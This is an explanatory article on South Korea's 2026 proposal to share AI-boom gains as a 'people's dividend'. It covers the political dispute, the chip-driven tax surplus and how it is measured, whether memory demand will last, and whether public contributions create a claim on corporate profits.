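# Do AI companies owe society a dividend? The debate over South Korea's 2026 proposal

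## What did South Korea's policy chief propose in May 2026?

The people's dividend is a proposal to return part of the gains from the artificial intelligence boom to all citizens. The name comes from South Korea, where Kim Yong-beom, then chief policy aide to President Lee Jae-myung, tentatively suggested the idea in a long Facebook post on the night of 11 May 2026. English-language newspapers have also translated the name as "national dividend" and "citizen dividend". Kim was writing about memory chip makers, above all Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, and the tax the state collects from them. Much of the discussion abroad has instead been about developers of AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

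People on both sides of the debate tend to mix up two questions. One is whether companies that grow rich on AI owe society more than they already pay. The other is what a government should do with revenue from existing taxes when a boom brings in far more than it planned. Kim's post touched on both, and Koreans spent the next days arguing about which one it was really about.

### The policy chief, the government and the chipmakers

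Kim is a career economic official who entered public service in 1987, worked at the finance ministry and the financial regulator, and rose to vice finance minister, according to The Korea Times' *Lee appoints veteran economic bureaucrat as presidential policy chief* (2025). Lee made Kim policy chief in June 2025, shortly after taking office. Kim oversaw economic, industrial and fiscal affairs and played a key part in the tariff negotiations with the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Presidential chief of staff for policy resigns amid criticism on economic policies* (2026). Kim also posted often on Facebook, where investors and politicians had learned to look for hints of policy before any announcement. They could never be sure whether a post reflected the government's position or only Kim's. The Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom's "AI National Dividend" the Cause of the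 KOSPI Plunge?* describes this as an ongoing problem that predated the May post.

Lee belongs to the ruling Democratic Party. The main opposition is the conservative People Power Party, led by Jang Dong-hyuk. For years Lee has promoted a "basic society", which AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* explains as a guaranteed minimum standard of living for every South Korean. The national AI plan published in February 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), includes an "AI basic society" as one of its twelve strategic fields. So the idea that AI's gains need to be spread was familiar in Lee's circle before Kim wrote about it.

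Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are South Korea's two big makers of memory chips, and they make up a large part of the KOSPI, the country's main share index. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers that a processor must fetch from memory repeatedly, so slow memory leaves an expensive processor idle. Data centres therefore buy a lot of DRAM, a computer's fast working memory, and particularly high-bandwidth memory, which consists of DRAM chips stacked and mounted close to the processor. KDI's *반도체산업, 위기에서 슈퍼사이클로* (2026), a magazine issue on the chip industry from a state research institute, treats this demand as central to what Koreans call the semiconductor "supercycle".

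### The argument of the post

Kim titled his text "A Country at a Different Level: Korea's Long-Term Strategy for the AI Era". Much of it concerned industrial strategy, as the long account in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026) shows, and the dividend depends on that part.

Kim began by arguing that the boom was not just the upswing of an ordinary business cycle. It looked like one, since exports were strong, chips were selling and the KOSPI was climbing. The memory chip industry has been through many such cycles: prices rise, makers build factories, and the resulting glut makes prices collapse. But Kim thought that anyone who read 2026 this way would keep getting it wrong, because AI is more than a software industry and is becoming a new kind of industrial infrastructure, with Korea at its center.

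Kim next argued that orders for memory would continue after the first data centres were full. Data centres first bought memory to train models. By 2026, he argued, they also needed it to run the trained models, and further demand would come from AI agents, "sovereign" systems that countries want under their own control, robots, and other machines steered by AI. In his account, each of these layers uses memory more intensively than the one before and adds to the earlier demand rather than replacing it, and the whole structure needs continual upgrading.

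Kim then turned to Korea's place in the supply chain. The United States leads in design and platforms but has a limited manufacturing base. China can manufacture enormous amounts but has trouble being trusted as a supplier. Korea makes memory, batteries, displays, power equipment and industrial automation all in one country, and Kim called this "full-stack" capability something close to geopolitical leverage. Combined with high technical barriers and a very small number of producers, he argued, it could move Korea from a cyclical export economy towards a "technology monopoly economy". Much of the coverage picked up that phrase, which describes an economy where scarcity is built in and companies earn excess profits year after year.

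Kim wrote all this as a hypothesis. Korea could for the first time become a country with lasting excess profits if the change in memory demand is structural, but Kim did not claim to have shown that it is.

Kim thought that, if left to the market, the gains would go mostly to people who already had a stake in productive assets: shareholders of the memory companies, key engineers, and owners of assets in and around Seoul. Much of the middle class might notice only side effects, such as a stronger won that makes imports cheaper, limited government transfers, and a modest rise in the value of what they own.

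Kim's post argued that the gains of the AI infrastructure era do not belong to particular companies alone, because they grew out of an industrial base that the whole population had built over half a century. Part of them should therefore be "structurally returned to all citizens". Kim also gave a more practical reason: spending some of the excess profits on social stability and on easing the costs of the transition was "part of the cost of maintaining the system", as quoted in Korea Economic Daily's *Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue*.

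The last part of the proposal concerned the budget. Kim expected the boom to produce record excess tax revenue, meaning receipts above the government's official forecast for the year. In an earlier post, Kim had predicted that revenue in 2026 and 2027 would probably reach historic levels if the boom held. The state also took in more than it expected during the chip boom of 2021 and 2022 but, according to Kim, spent the money without agreeing on principles in advance. The new cycle could be far larger. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) quotes the warning that letting the money flow away again could waste a "once-in-a-lifetime historical opportunity".

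Kim's model for doing better was Norway, which in the 1990s began putting its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and passes the returns on to society under fiscal rules. Kim granted that Korea's situation is different. (Norway's state already owned the oil, whereas Samsung's factories are the company's own property.) But Kim held that both countries face the same question of how to turn structural excess profits into something lasting for society, and provisionally called an answer the "people's dividend."

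### What Kim left open

Anyone who came to the post looking for a payment scheme would have been disappointed. Kim said that the principle mattered more than any particular programme, and offered a list of things the money might become:

- start-up capital for young entrepreneurs
- a basic income for farming and fishing communities
- support for artists
- stronger pensions for the elderly
- education accounts to help people through the transition to an AI economy

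Kim also mentioned paying down the national debt and building up a sovereign wealth fund as a long-term reserve, The Asia Business Daily reported.

An ordinary dividend goes to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, and a reader who sees "all citizens" next to the word will probably expect everyone to receive the same sum. Most of Kim's examples would help particular groups, and paying down debt gives no one any money directly. The examples do fit the rest of the post, which proposed a "national redesign" with chapters on entrepreneurship, culture and immigration. In it Kim suggested guaranteeing everyone one chance in life to start a business, with a safety net for those who fail. Kim also treated arts spending as a form of distribution, arguing that meaning and expression are what remain for people once AI takes over routine production. But "dividend" was an odd word for this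 programme, and it caused Kim considerable trouble over the following days.

Kim wrote that the people's dividend is a hollow idea without excess tax revenue. Kim added that if the argument about the boom is right, letting the proceeds drain away without any guiding principle could be the more irresponsible choice.

Kim's claim that the whole nation built the industrial base is a moral claim about what companies owe. His conclusion is a more modest suggestion about how to budget money the state would collect anyway, under tax law he did not propose to change. Someone who thinks Samsung's shareholders earned all of their profit can still agree that the government should decide in advance how to use a surplus. Kim never asked the companies to pay more than they do now, but someone who takes the half-century of shared effort seriously might ask why they shouldn't.

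### Did Kim want to take company profits?

Many readers noticed Kim's moral claim but missed his suggestion. On 12 May, when the KOSPI fell by as much as 5.1% before recovering part of the loss, news reports differed on what he wanted. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026) opened by saying that Kim wanted to pay citizens a dividend "using taxes on AI profits", which is accurate but leaves unclear whether those taxes were existing or new. Semafor wrote that citizens should "share in the profits" of the chip boom, then turned to the universal incomes, funded by taxes on AI companies, that the heads of American AI developers have suggested. In Seoul, Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) described the plan as returning part of the chipmakers' excess profits to the public, and in the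 next sentence as redistributing excess tax revenue.

The difference is large for a company. If the state seized profits or ordered firms to pay them out, shareholders would lose money they had counted on. A windfall tax, an additional tax on profits judged unusually high, would also cost them money, though less. If the government only spends its existing corporate tax receipts in a new way, the company's accounts do not change.

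Kim told reporters the same day that he meant only the last of these. He said the idea was to use excess tax revenue that had grown by itself, not to impose a new windfall tax on corporate profits. The presidential office distanced itself from the post, calling it "a personal opinion unrelated to any internal discussion or review", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal*.

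The alarm had some basis. Korea Economic Daily pointed out that Kim had repeatedly written "excess profit" and "surplus earnings" alongside "extra tax revenue", at a sensitive time when Samsung's unions were demanding larger bonuses out of record earnings. The post ended with the hope that Korea would be the first nation to return the excess profits of the AI age to human lives. A hurried investor could easily think that the profits themselves were the target. But on that reading, the passages on the 2021–22 surplus and on the hollowness of the idea without excess tax revenue make little sense. A plan to seize profits, or to impose a new tax on them, would not depend on ordinary tax receipts beating a forecast. Kim's clarification is consistent with what the post had said the night before, so there is no need to treat it as a retreat.

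### The parties respond

The People Power Party attacked the proposal at once. Park Su-young, the party's secretary on the parliamentary finance committee, responded first, saying that the presidential office was moving towards socialism and that Kim wanted a "corporate profit distribution system". Park also argued that the chip industry is cyclical, that nobody knows when this boom will end, and that companies that hand their operating profits to unions and citizens will have nothing left to invest in the technological race. At a party event in North Gyeongsang province, with local elections approaching, Jang Dong-hyuk asked whether taking and redistributing companies' earnings was not "something only the Communist Party does".

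Kim's post proposed no new burden on the companies, so both attacks are wrong to assume that they would have to pay more. Governments ordinarily tax company profits and spend the revenue on other people, and the People Power Party does not consider this communism when it governs. Park's concern about investment has more merit in general, but it applies only to proposals that would place a new burden on companies.

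An Do-geol, a Democratic Party member of the same finance committee, responded on Facebook that Kim wanted to set systematic rules before a flood of corporate tax revenue arrived, so that the government would not spend it arbitrarily in the short term. An said nobody would force companies to share their profits, and that describing the idea as the state making firms pay the public distracted from the point. An also said that calling it socialist was wasteful politicking.

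Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the People Power Party, made a stronger objection. He criticized the concept of "excess profits" itself, because somebody would have to decide where normal profit ends and excess begins. Kim's clarification does not fully answer this objection. A tax surplus is measured against the revenue forecast, so it does not require that decision, but Kim still used the idea of excess profits to justify returning the money, and a later government could take the idea more literally.

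Criticism also came from inside the president's advisory system. Lee Byung-tae, an emeritus professor at the university KAIST and vice-chair of a presidential committee on regulation, said that the state could not campaign for better corporate governance in the name of shareholders while trying to determine how companies' profits should serve its policies. A few days later, he called the dividend the product of a feudal view of the company, Park Seo-young (2026) reported in *이병태 "국민배당은 봉건적 기업관 산물…시장·주주권 침해"*.

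The Democratic Party was more cautious than An. Its floor spokesperson, Lee Joo-hee, said only that the party would review the idea and make a statement if needed. One unnamed official in the ruling camp granted that posts like Kim's bring long-term questions into public debate early, but wanted more careful wording so close to an election. Some in the party did want something similar. On 28 April, two weeks before Kim's post, the lawmaker Moon Geum-joo had urged the government to return a share of the chip boom to rural communities. Moon's reasoning differed from Kim's. Moon argued that farmers and fishermen had borne the damage from free trade agreements that opened Korea's markets to foreign food, and that the semiconductor boom was a result of their sacrifice. This argument supports compensating those groups for their losses, but not paying people outside them, such as office workers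 in Seoul.

### President Lee's intervention

The presidential office had treated the matter as one official's personal views, but the next day, 13 May, President Lee addressed it himself. He shared a news report of Park Su-young's criticism on X and wrote that Kim had been talking about distributing excess tax revenue to the public. Lee said some media outlets had edited Kim's remarks to spread "malicious fake news" that the plan was to distribute companies' excess profits, and had continued even after Kim explained what he meant.

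Lee's post reported what Kim had said and did not announce a policy, but its English versions differ on whether Kim had said a plan was already under review. *President Lee Calls Reports on Kim Yong-beom's Remarks About Corporate Excess Profits* (Sung, 2026) translates Kim's remark as "a review of a plan" to distribute the revenue. In The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), Kim had said that the government "is reviewing a plan", which would conflict with the presidential office's insistence a day earlier that it was not reviewing one. Lee's decision to correct the record in public suggests that he did not want the idea forgotten. His summary was narrower than Kim's proposal, however, because it mentioned distributing the revenue to the public but left out debt reduction and a reserve fund, which Kim had included among the possible uses.

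Lee was right on the substance, though "fake news" was too strong for some of the coverage, given how Kim had written. On 14 May the presidential office sent Bloomberg a formal letter saying that Kim had never advocated redistributing corporate profits, imposing a windfall tax or transferring private earnings to the public. Bloomberg then issued a correction saying that the proposal concerned excess tax revenue from AI profits and noting the official position that this was Kim's personal view. On 21 May Lee praised the correction and told some Korean outlets to learn from it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Praises Bloomberg's Correction on 'National Dividend'*. By then the government had made it reasonably clear that the dividend would use existing taxes and was not yet policy.

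Kim left office on 1 September 2026. The Korea Times linked his departure to other disputes, over a housing tax plan and over high-risk funds that multiply the daily moves of a single company's shares and had lost small investors a lot of money. It did not mention the dividend. Politicians continued to debate the idea. On 30 November the Democratic Party's leader, Kim Min-seok, suggested paying out some of the excess tax revenue from the semiconductor boom as a people's dividend or "K-bonus" while real incomes were falling, Lee Ha-young (2026) reported in *김민석, 반도체 초과세수 국민배당 제안에 비판 쏟아지자 재반박 "국민 기여 있다"*. Jang Dong-hyuk replied that people need jobs, not dividends. In December parliament financed a Future Fund to invest tax revenue from the boom.

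## What money was to be shared, and will it last?

By June 2026, Koreans were discussing the people's dividend alongside chip workers' bonuses, a "social solidarity wage" suggested by the labour minister, and a state investment fund. The Asia Business Daily editorial *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?* treats them all as answers to one question about sharing the gains of AI. But the money would come from different sources, and different people would have to give it up.

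### Who would pay?

If the state ordered Samsung and SK hynix to hand over part of their profits, as Park Su-young feared, their shareholders would lose the most. Workers might lose too, since both companies pay large performance bonuses. The companies would also have less left for new factories.

A windfall tax would take a smaller share. Shareholders would again bear the immediate cost, and others might bear some of it later if the companies invested less in response. Han Dong-hoon's question of where normal profit ends would also be hard to answer, because the industry earns enormous sums in some years and loses money in others.

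Kim meant the surplus from existing taxes rather than either of these, which would cost the companies nothing extra. But the South Korean government ran a deficit of 32.0 trillion won, excluding the social security funds, in the first nine months of 2026, and it owed 1,369.4 trillion won at the end of September, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026). Each won paid out as a dividend is therefore a won the government has to borrow, or at least debt it could have avoided. Edaily's *반도체 호황에 초과세수 63조* (2026) reported that in October the government began using the extra revenue to issue several trillion won less in bonds. The cost of the dividend falls on future taxpayers, or on whoever would have benefited if the government had spent the money differently.

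The public could also own shares in the companies and collect dividends. If a state fund bought the shares at the market price, taxpayers would put up the money and carry the risk that the price falls. If a law made the companies issue new shares to the fund for free, existing shareholders would pay, because each would own a smaller part of the company. Shareholder payouts can be large. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026 through dividends and share buybacks, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

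A plan can combine the last two sources, which probably explains some of the confusion. Koo Yooncheol, the deputy prime minister for the economy, wanted to put surplus tax revenue from chips into a Korean sovereign wealth fund. The fund would invest the money, and the public would benefit from the returns. Kim's comparison with Norway suggests something similar. In both cases, the companies would pay only the tax they already owe.

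### From chip profits to tax receipts

A chipmaker's operating profit is its sales minus the costs of running the business. Its tax is based instead on its taxable income, which excludes the profits of subsidiaries. As Kwon Seo-a (2026) points out in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 상반기 법인세 11.2조…역대 두번째*, tax credits for research and for building factories in Korea then reduce the bill, so multiplying operating profit by the tax rate doesn't give the tax owed.

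The timing matters even more. Companies whose financial year ends in December make an interim payment on their first-half profits in August, which those in large business groups can spread over August and September. They settle the rest the following March. During a boom, the tax therefore arrives well after the profits, as the two chipmakers' figures show:

| Trillion won | Samsung Electronics | SK hynix | Together |
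|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, first half of 2025 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| Operating profit, first half of 2026 | 146.7 | 98.2 | 244.9 |
| Operating profit, third quarter of 2026 | 107.4 | 83.3 | 190.7 |
| Corporate tax paid, first half of 2026 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

The half-year figures come from Kwon and from The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). SK hynix paid nearly twice as much tax as Samsung in the first half of 2026 despite earning much less, because most of this tax was on 2025 profits. SK hynix had earned more than Samsung in the first half of that year.

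Those 11.2 trillion won were the pair's second-highest half-year total, after 12.66 trillion in the first half of 2019, which followed the 2018 memory boom. (The Korea Times gives 15.63 trillion for that half-year, but Kwon's breakdown shows that this is the total for all of 2019.) Both records will almost certainly fall once the companies pay tax on their 2026 earnings. In August Seoul Shinmun's *‘삼전닉스’ 법인세 11조원… 호황 뒤엔 美·中 이중 압박* (2026) reported a forecast that their yearly tax bill could reach 100 trillion won.

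In the third quarter, Samsung earned 106.5 of its 107.4 trillion won from semiconductors, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Its other businesses, including phones and televisions, contributed the remaining 0.9 trillion. The finance ministry expects the two chipmakers to make 638 trillion won in operating profit in 2026, up from 91 trillion in 2025. They had made about 436 trillion by the end of September, so they would need a fourth quarter slightly better than the record third to reach the ministry's forecast.

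The boom showed up in tax revenue when companies made their interim payments. *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (Jun, 2026) reported that analysts at KB Securities had predicted the two chipmakers alone would pay around 50 trillion won or more. Corporate tax revenue from all companies was 4.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier by the end of July and 51.9 trillion higher by the end of September, so about 47 trillion of the increase arrived in two months. These totals do not separate out the chipmakers, but such a large increase would be very hard to explain without them. Corporate tax revenue in September alone was 36.2 trillion won, almost three times as much as in September 2025, according to *S. Korea's tax revenue surges 91.6 pct in September* (Xinhua, 2026).

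### How large was the surplus?

The size of a tax surplus depends on the forecast as well as the receipts, and the 2026 forecast changed during the year. The original budget assumed national tax revenue of 390.2 trillion won. By the time parliament passed a supplementary budget in April, the government had raised that figure to 415.4 trillion won because of strong chip exports. In June, Jung Won-il's *반도체 호황에 초과세수...전망치 15조 웃돌아* (2026) reported an estimate that receipts would exceed the new forecast by 16.1 trillion won. The estimate was based on the share of annual revenue that usually comes in by April. This method is sensible in an ordinary year, but it could not account for the chipmakers' huge payments in August and September.

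On 30 September the finance ministry raised its estimate of tax revenue for the year to 478.6 trillion won. Korea Pro's *South Korea's tax windfall gives Seoul new room to spend* (2026) puts this 63.2 trillion, or 15.2 percent, above the supplementary budget. It is also 104.7 trillion more than the government collected in 2025. The surplus over the original budget would be larger, at 88.4 trillion, because the government had in effect already budgeted for about 25 trillion won from the boom before Kim wrote his post.

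The latest receipts fit the new estimate. The government collected 385.0 trillion won through September and 47.1 trillion in October, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's Oct tax revenue grows in double digits* (2026). The total of 432.1 trillion is already above the April forecast for the whole year. To reach the ministry's figure, the government needs to collect another 46.5 trillion in November and December.

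The extra revenue is often called chip money, which is only partly right. Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026) gives the ministry's new estimate for corporate tax as 136.4 trillion won, up from 101.3 trillion in the supplementary budget. Corporate tax therefore accounts for about 35 of the 63 trillion in extra revenue. Much of the rest comes from taxes on share trading and from income tax, which rose partly because employees in the chip and financial industries received large bonuses. The chip boom contributed to all of this, since the two chipmakers weigh so heavily in the KOSPI, but workers and investors paid the income and share-trading taxes. If a dividend returned the excess to "all citizens", some would get back money they had paid themselves.

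In the new estimate, the ministry expects corporate tax to grow by only 61 percent, even though it expects the chipmakers' profits to be seven times higher than in 2025. One reason is that corporate tax also comes from other companies, which aren't having a similar boom. Another is that the chipmakers will pay most of the tax on their second-half profits in March 2027. This delay is a large part of why the ministry forecasts 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax for 2027, more than it expects from income tax.

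### Two ways of counting extra tax

Kim wrote about excess tax revenue, which is measured against the official forecast. In August the budget ministry introduced the concept of windfall revenue, the amount by which receipts exceed their long-term trend. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026) reports that the ministry attributes excess revenue to short-term shocks or forecasting errors, and windfall revenue to structural change or a major swing in the economy, such as an industrial supercycle. The ministry calculates the trend from the average annual growth of domestic tax revenue over the past ten years, according to Jun (2026), in *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*.

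Suppose the trend implies receipts of 300 trillion won next year, but the ministry expects a chip boom, forecasts 400 trillion, and collects exactly that. The windfall revenue is 100 trillion, because receipts exceed the trend by that amount, and the excess tax revenue is zero, because receipts match the forecast. If the ministry had missed the boom and forecast 300 trillion, the same 100 trillion would have counted as both.

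This creates a problem for Kim's proposal as he worded it. Kim said the dividend would be hollow without excess tax revenue, but the size of that excess depends on how far officials underestimate revenue. The government expects far more corporate tax in 2027 than in 2026. If revenue matches that forecast, there will be no excess, and a dividend tied strictly to excess revenue would pay nothing at the height of the boom. Kim can hardly have wanted that, because he was looking for a principle for using money from the boom. Windfall revenue is much closer to what he was describing.

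The newer concept has weaknesses too. The ministry puts windfall revenue at 162.3 trillion won for 2027 and wants to use it for the Future Fund. Lee Hyo-jung (2026) explains in *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?* that this is the part of next year's tax budget above the trend line, separate from the 2026 excess. The figure is therefore a forecast of money that companies have not yet paid, some of it on profits they have not yet made. The trend will also shift if the boom continues, because strong years raise the ten-year average. After enough of them, the ministry's formula would treat part of the boom as normal.

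### Will the demand for memory last?

Kim's main reasons for thinking the boom might be structural were the running of AI models, AI agents and robotics.

The first two have a sound technical basis. A developer trains a given model once, but the model has to be in memory whenever anyone uses it. Memory also has to hold a working record of the text being processed, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users. An agent that works on a task for hours processes far more text than a chatbot that answers one question. Better engineering reduces the need for memory, since a compressed model needs less of it for the same work. But if AI gets cheaper as a result, people could use more of it, so it's hard to know in advance which effect will be larger.

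The current boom does not rest on one product. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix sold more ordinary server memory and more storage drives for data centres, as well as more high-bandwidth memory. The company expects AI used by businesses and consumers to drive demand in the short term, and self-driving cars and robots to do so only in the medium to long term, according to Yang Liang (2026) in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. Kim's third reason is therefore a prediction, and the 2026 tax figures can't be evidence for it.

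The best evidence for a lasting change is SK hynix's long-term supply agreements with 14 major customers, including large cloud companies. These agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. They usually run for five years, and prices follow the market within an agreed range, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*. A memory maker that has already sold much of its future output is less vulnerable to a sudden glut. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, sees the contracts as a sign that the industry is moving away from boom and bust toward steadier business, but adds "for now".

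The chipmakers' own forecasts are optimistic. Samsung expects demand from AI to far exceed supply in 2027, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 because advanced memory is getting harder to make and factories take a long time to build. Both companies benefit if customers and investors believe this, but they also know their order books better than anyone else, so their forecasts deserve some weight, at least for the next year or two.

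### Can demand stay high while profits fall?

Even if Kim is right about demand, the excess profits may not last. Profits depend on prices, which can fall while demand is growing if supply grows faster.

SK hynix's third quarter shows how much difference this makes. The company had an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion, so its costs were about 21 trillion. If it had sold the same quantity at the same cost but at prices 30 percent lower, sales would have been about 73 trillion and profit would have been 38 percent lower, at about 52 trillion. Memory prices have fallen by more than 30 percent in past slumps.

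That lower profit would still be about three times what SK hynix earned in the whole first half of 2025. If profits fell a long way but stayed very large by older standards, the government could collect windfall revenue, because receipts were above the trend, and still have less money than it had budgeted for.

More supply is on the way. SK hynix plans to invest much more in 2027 than in 2026, partly because its first factory in Yongin is due to start operating. Seoul Shinmun describes producers racing to expand capacity for high-bandwidth memory while Chinese memory makers try to catch up. The United States is also considering chip tariffs and pressing the Korean companies to build factories there, which could move some of their taxable profit out of Korea. The technical barriers and small number of producers that Kim was counting on already existed before the industry's last slump and did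 not prevent it.

In that slump, SK hynix and Samsung's chip division both made operating losses in 2023, and tax revenue suffered for two years. Corporate tax receipts fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, according to *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (Park, 2026). Total tax revenue was 56.4 trillion won below forecast in 2023 and 30.8 trillion below in 2024. The combined shortfall of 87.2 trillion is larger than the 63.2 trillion by which the government expects to beat its forecast in 2026.

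Income tax has been much steadier, so the problem comes from relying on corporate tax, which Korea now does more than before. Lee Tae-suk of the state research institute KDI said in September that the size of the revenue increase and the uncertainty around it were both "well beyond what we would normally see".

Kim's claim looks strong for 2027 and gets weaker each year after. The March 2027 tax payments will include the balance due on the second half of 2026, and the companies have already reported record profits for July to September. The supply contracts offer some protection for 2027 and 2028, but they leave up to half of SK hynix's capacity uncommitted and allow prices to change. A slump that began in late 2027 would reduce tax receipts mostly in 2028. Beyond 2028, there is little evidence except the chipmakers' expectations.

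This would be a serious problem if people came to expect a payment every year, but not if the government shared out excess revenue only when it had some. If Korea had promised during the 2022 boom to pay an annual dividend from excess tax revenue, it would have had no such revenue to pay it from in 2023 or 2024.

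## Do AI profits depend on what the public built?

Even if the boom ends in 2028, Samsung and SK hynix will have earned enormous sums from it, and Kim thought citizens had a claim on part of the gains because the whole country had helped make them possible. People outside Korea say something similar about the developers of AI models. The idea is easier to assess as an argument with three premises:

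1. AI profits depend on things the public supplied, such as infrastructure, education, energy and knowledge.
2. Anyone who supplies something a profit depends on has a right to part of that profit.
3. Companies have not already paid the public for these things through taxes, wages and bills.

According to the public contribution argument, if all three claims are true, the companies owe society more than they pay now. Historical records can show what the public supplied. Whether supplying it creates a debt is a moral question, and whether the companies have already paid that debt is partly an accounting question.

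### Kim's version and Dans's version

Kim says the public's contribution is the country's industrial base, and The Asia Business Daily quotes him calling the return of part of the gains "the legitimacy and principle of the design". The claim needs specific examples of public contributions, which Korean history can provide.

Enrique Dans, a professor of innovation at IE University in Spain, has made a more detailed case about AI developers and their data centres. Almost three weeks before Kim's post, Dans (2026), in *¿Cae mal la inteligencia artificial?*, asked how to redistribute what machines produce as they take over human work. In June, Dans (2026), in *¿Y si la inteligencia artificial tuviera accionistas ciudadanos?*, wrote that AI is made from collective knowledge, public infrastructure, universities, taxpayer-funded research, the internet, and content that millions of people created.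 He asked why the surplus should be private if the raw material is social. Later that month, Dans (2026), in *¿De quién es la inteligencia artificial?*, found it odd that people resist this reasoning for AI when they readily accept it for Norwegian and Alaskan oil.

In the July column *Centros de datos, contenidos y electricidad*, Dans (2026) argues that data centres use up electricity, water, land, grid capacity and tax incentives, and that the companies leave everyone else to pay much of the cost. He wants the companies to pay the full cost, including grid reinforcement. He also mocks the suggestion that AI companies might give society 5 percent, calling it a tip.

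Only part of this argument applies to Korean chipmakers. The point about content concerns only the model developers, since Samsung did not need online writing to make memory chips. Dans contrasts data centres, which employ few people once they are running, with traditional factories, which brought thousands of jobs, local suppliers and industrial know-how. Samsung and SK hynix run factories of the traditional kind, so the complaint about data centres may even count in their favour.

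### What did the Korean public put into memory chips?

Samsung began making DRAM in 1983, with a chip design licensed from the American company Micron and manufacturing technology from Sharp in Japan. It was a risky private investment that lost money for several years. The state became a major partner in 1986, when it made the 4-megabit DRAM, then two generations ahead, a national project. A government laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, coordinated the work of Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) with university researchers. Linsu Kim, a management scholar who studied Samsung's rise in the 1990s, estimated that the project cost about 110 million dollars over three years and that the government paid 57 percent.

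That makes about 63 million dollars of public money. SK hynix, which descends from Hyundai's chip business, earned roughly a thousand times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. One could conclude that the public made an excellent investment and never collected on it, or that such a small sum can't explain much of what happened over the next forty years. The amount alone isn't enough to tell which is right, because a little support at the right moment can matter more than a lot later.

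The state's role in SK hynix's survival is easier to see. Hyundai absorbed LG's chip business in 1999, under government pressure, and took on more debt than it could carry. By 2001 the merged company, renamed Hynix, was close to collapse. Its creditors extended loans and exchanged debt for shares. They included the state-owned Korea Development Bank and commercial banks that the state had taken over after the 1997 financial crisis. The United States treated the rescue as a subsidy directed by the Korean government and in 2003 imposed duties of about 44 percent on Hynix's memory chips. Korea insisted that the banks had made commercial decisions. In either case, taxpayers had recently bailed out several of those banks, and without the banks' help SK hynix would probably not exist today.

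Present support is much larger. In 2023 parliament raised the tax credit for large companies that invest in chip factories from 8 to 15 percent, and in 2025 it raised it to 20 percent. A company that buys 10 trillion won of qualifying equipment can therefore take 2 trillion won off its tax bill, so the public in effect pays a fifth of the cost. A minimum tax limits how much of the credit a company can use in one year. Research spending earns higher credits.

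Education is harder to count. The state founded the science university KAIST in 1971, when Korea had few places to train research engineers, and in 2022 the government announced a plan to train 150,000 people for the chip industry over ten years. But families also pay a great deal, and roughly half of Korean spending on higher education comes from private sources. Samsung has paid for some of its own training, for instance by setting up a semiconductor department with Sungkyunkwan University in 2006. Engineers also receive part of the return on their education as salaries and bonuses.

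The factories that the two companies are building and planning in Yongin, south of Seoul, also depend on large supplies of power and water. When complete, they should need about 15 gigawatts of electricity, in a country whose demand peaked at about 97 gigawatts in August 2024. The government planned a 2.2 trillion won system that could deliver more than a million tonnes of water a day to the site. K-water, the state water company, normally recovers most of such spending through the price of water, so the companies would normally repay much of it through their bills. The government also offered a subsidy for power lines in 2025, covering 70 percent of what the companies would have paid to put the lines to Yongin and nearby Pyeongtaek underground.

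So Korean chip profits do depend on things the public supplied, and for SK hynix it is hard to see how anyone could deny it. Even AI companies talk this way when it suits them. OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) credits the country's industrial and digital infrastructure and its talent with giving it the foundations to become an AI powerhouse. (A foreword addressed to a government one hopes to do business with is weak evidence, but it would be awkward for the company to argue the opposite later.)

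Still, the public inputs do much more to explain why Korea has a memory industry than to explain that industry's 2026 profits. The laboratories, universities and power lines already existed in 2023, when SK hynix and Samsung's chip division lost money. The difference in 2026 was the higher price of memory. Breeze in Busan's *Korea Is Selling the Bottleneck of the AI Economy* (2026) describes AI memory as a bottleneck, and this kind of scarcity lets a few producers charge far more than their costs. The demand came mostly from American technology companies' heavy spending on data centres, not from Korean taxpayers.

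The public outside Korea also supplied some of the inputs. Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer, invented DRAM in the United States in the 1960s. The most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips come from the Dutch company ASML, which built on decades of research that American and European governments helped fund. If "the public" means everyone whose taxes ever went into memory chips, most of the public lives outside Korea.

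### Does a contribution create a debt?

Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the rich owe society a payment as a matter of justice. He held that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. A farmer who cleared a field owned only the improvement, and therefore owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land underneath. Since nobody could separate the land from the work that had gone into it, Paine proposed to collect the rent when property passed to heirs, at a rate of about a tenth. The money would go into a fund that gave every person, rich or poor, 15 pounds at age 21 and 10 pounds a year from age 50.

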